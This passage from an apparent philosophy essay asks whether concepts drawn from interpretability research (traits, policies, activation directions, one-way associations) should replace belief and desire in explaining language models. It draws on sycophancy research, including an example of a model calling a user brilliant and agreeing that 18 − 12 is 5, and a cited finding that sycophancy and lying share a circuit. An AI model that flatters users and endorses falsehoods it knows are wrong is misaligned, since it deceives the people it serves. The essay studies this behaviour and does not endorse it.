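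Like a desire, a trait explains a steady tendency across many situations, but it has no particular object. We can know that a model is sycophantic without knowing which outcome it is trying to bring about or what it would do if flattery stopped working.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it doesn't include goals. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a certain threshold. Its choices fitted a simple rule that combined the threshold with its confidence, but it declined much more readily than instructed. When it was 80 percent confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80 percent, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent. The rule predicts these choices without including a desire to avoid mistakes. However, it covers only answering and declining, whereas someone who wants to avoid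 mistakes may also check her work or ask for help.

In reinforcement learning, a value estimate is a prediction of the total reward that will follow from a situation. If a chess program gets a reward of 1 for each win and nothing otherwise, a position from which it wins 60 percent of its games has a value of 0.6. The estimate helps guide choice, as a desire does, but it can be wrong about the facts, as a belief can. So it doesn't fit neatly into either category. A language model doesn't have to contain such an estimate, because methods like REINFORCE can train it without one.

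### One false answer, explained in two ways

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says she believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model calls her brilliant and agrees. Suppose the model answers 6 when nobody has suggested an answer. In everyday terms, it believes the answer is 6 but wants to please her more than it wants to be right, so it says 5. In the new terms, its activations lie far along one direction for false agreement and another for praise, which makes the agreement and the praise in its reply more likely.

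The researchers looked for such directions using arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models could state correctly. In the early layers of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for agreeing with a false claim and with a true one were almost identical. By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles, though the angle narrowed somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

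They then strengthened false agreement, strengthened praise or weakened true agreement. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour they targeted | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 billion | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, 30 billion | True agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen, 30 billion | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
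| Llama, 8 billion | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | True agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The new terms predict these results better. If a single desire to please produced both agreement and praise, we might expect strengthening one to strengthen the other, but it mostly did not. However, the Qwen model almost never agreed falsely on these questions before the intervention, so the researchers were mainly producing sycophancy rather than explaining it. On harder questions, where the model already agreed with users' false claims about half the time, the researchers could still change false agreement separately, but less cleanly.

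The explanation by belief and desire predicts more of what happens in ordinary conversation than the direction for false agreement does. We would expect the model to say 7 if the user had said 7, and 6 if she had said 6 or given no answer. We might also expect it to overpraise her poems. We can make these predictions without looking inside the model, though some of them may be wrong. The direction does not specify which false answer the model will give, so to predict that we would also have to read the user's message.

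The experiment does not clearly count against everyday psychology either. Someone who wants to please can agree, offer praise or do both, and strengthening one of these habits does not necessarily strengthen the desire behind it. Everyday psychology also distinguishes between agreeing sincerely and agreeing with what one knows to be false, and the model's middle layers separate the same two cases. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit. Such a circuit is what we would expect if the model knows that it is agreeing with something false.

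### Whether the new concepts are really new

An eliminativist can object that generalised attitudes repeat the alchemist's defence of his four spirits. If even a thermostat has a goal and a representation of the temperature, it is hard to imagine a discovery showing that AI systems lack such attitudes. The objection is right about the broad category. Chalmers's principle that a system tends to do what it believes will achieve its goals does little to answer it, because he treats the principle as close to a definition. But a particular entry in a thought log can be false, as when the log lists winning as a chess program's goal but the program throws away won games whenever it can capture a queen.

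Realists object that the new concepts are just belief and desire under other names. The judgements and goals in Chalmers's chess log, for example, would fit in Fodor's belief box and desire box. Rational choice theory has long used probabilities and utilities, and its supporters usually see them as more precise versions of belief and desire. Quine doubted that there was any interesting difference between explaining mental states as physical states and eliminating them. But if the new concepts only make the old ones more precise, Savitt would call the change conservative, and people who said that the model believed something would have been roughly right.

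### A test for a successor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that new concepts could replace belief and desire in the way that more precise terms for infectious agents replaced talk of germs. "Germ" covers both bacteria and viruses. Doctors who distinguish them can predict that antibiotics will help with one infection and not another, which they could not do if they knew only that both patients had germs.

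A real successor to belief or desire should likewise group cases differently from the everyday concept, and predict new cases better because of that difference. To check that the new grouping improves the predictions, we can put the cases back into their old groups and see whether the predictions get worse.

Replacing belief with a single probability improves only slightly on the everyday concept. It distinguishes an answer the model gives with 60 percent confidence from one it gives with 95 percent, which helps predict when the model will decline to answer. But everyday language already makes a similar distinction with "fairly sure" and "certain".

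Kumaran and colleagues have a better candidate. They measured a model's confidence from the probabilities of its answers, and also by showing the model its own answer and asking how likely it was to be right. The two measures correlated only modestly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models they tested, each measure improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. Treating the model's confidence as one thing, as we ordinarily would, would therefore make the predictions worse. Still, people do sometimes distinguish a first impression from their opinion of it on reflection, so the new grouping is not entirely foreign to everyday psychology.

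Dividing sycophancy into agreement and praise also improves some predictions, but it replaces the idea of a character trait rather than belief or desire. The division between sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may not carry over from one model to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the representations of the two were more unified in a Gemma model and more distinct in a Llama model. Categories that fit only one model could help engineers who work on that model, but they would not generally replace everyday psychology.

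The facts in a model's weights may be the clearest case for regrouping beliefs themselves. Someone who believes that a certain woman is Tom Cruise's mother normally also believes that he is her son, and we would hardly count these as two beliefs. But GPT-4 answered questions about the pair reliably in only one direction, and ROME's edits are also reliable in only one direction. A concept of one-way association, which counts the two directions separately, predicts both results, and we would lose those predictions if we merged the two into one belief. When such a fact is in the prompt, however, a model can usually use it in both directions, so the everyday concept predicts better there.
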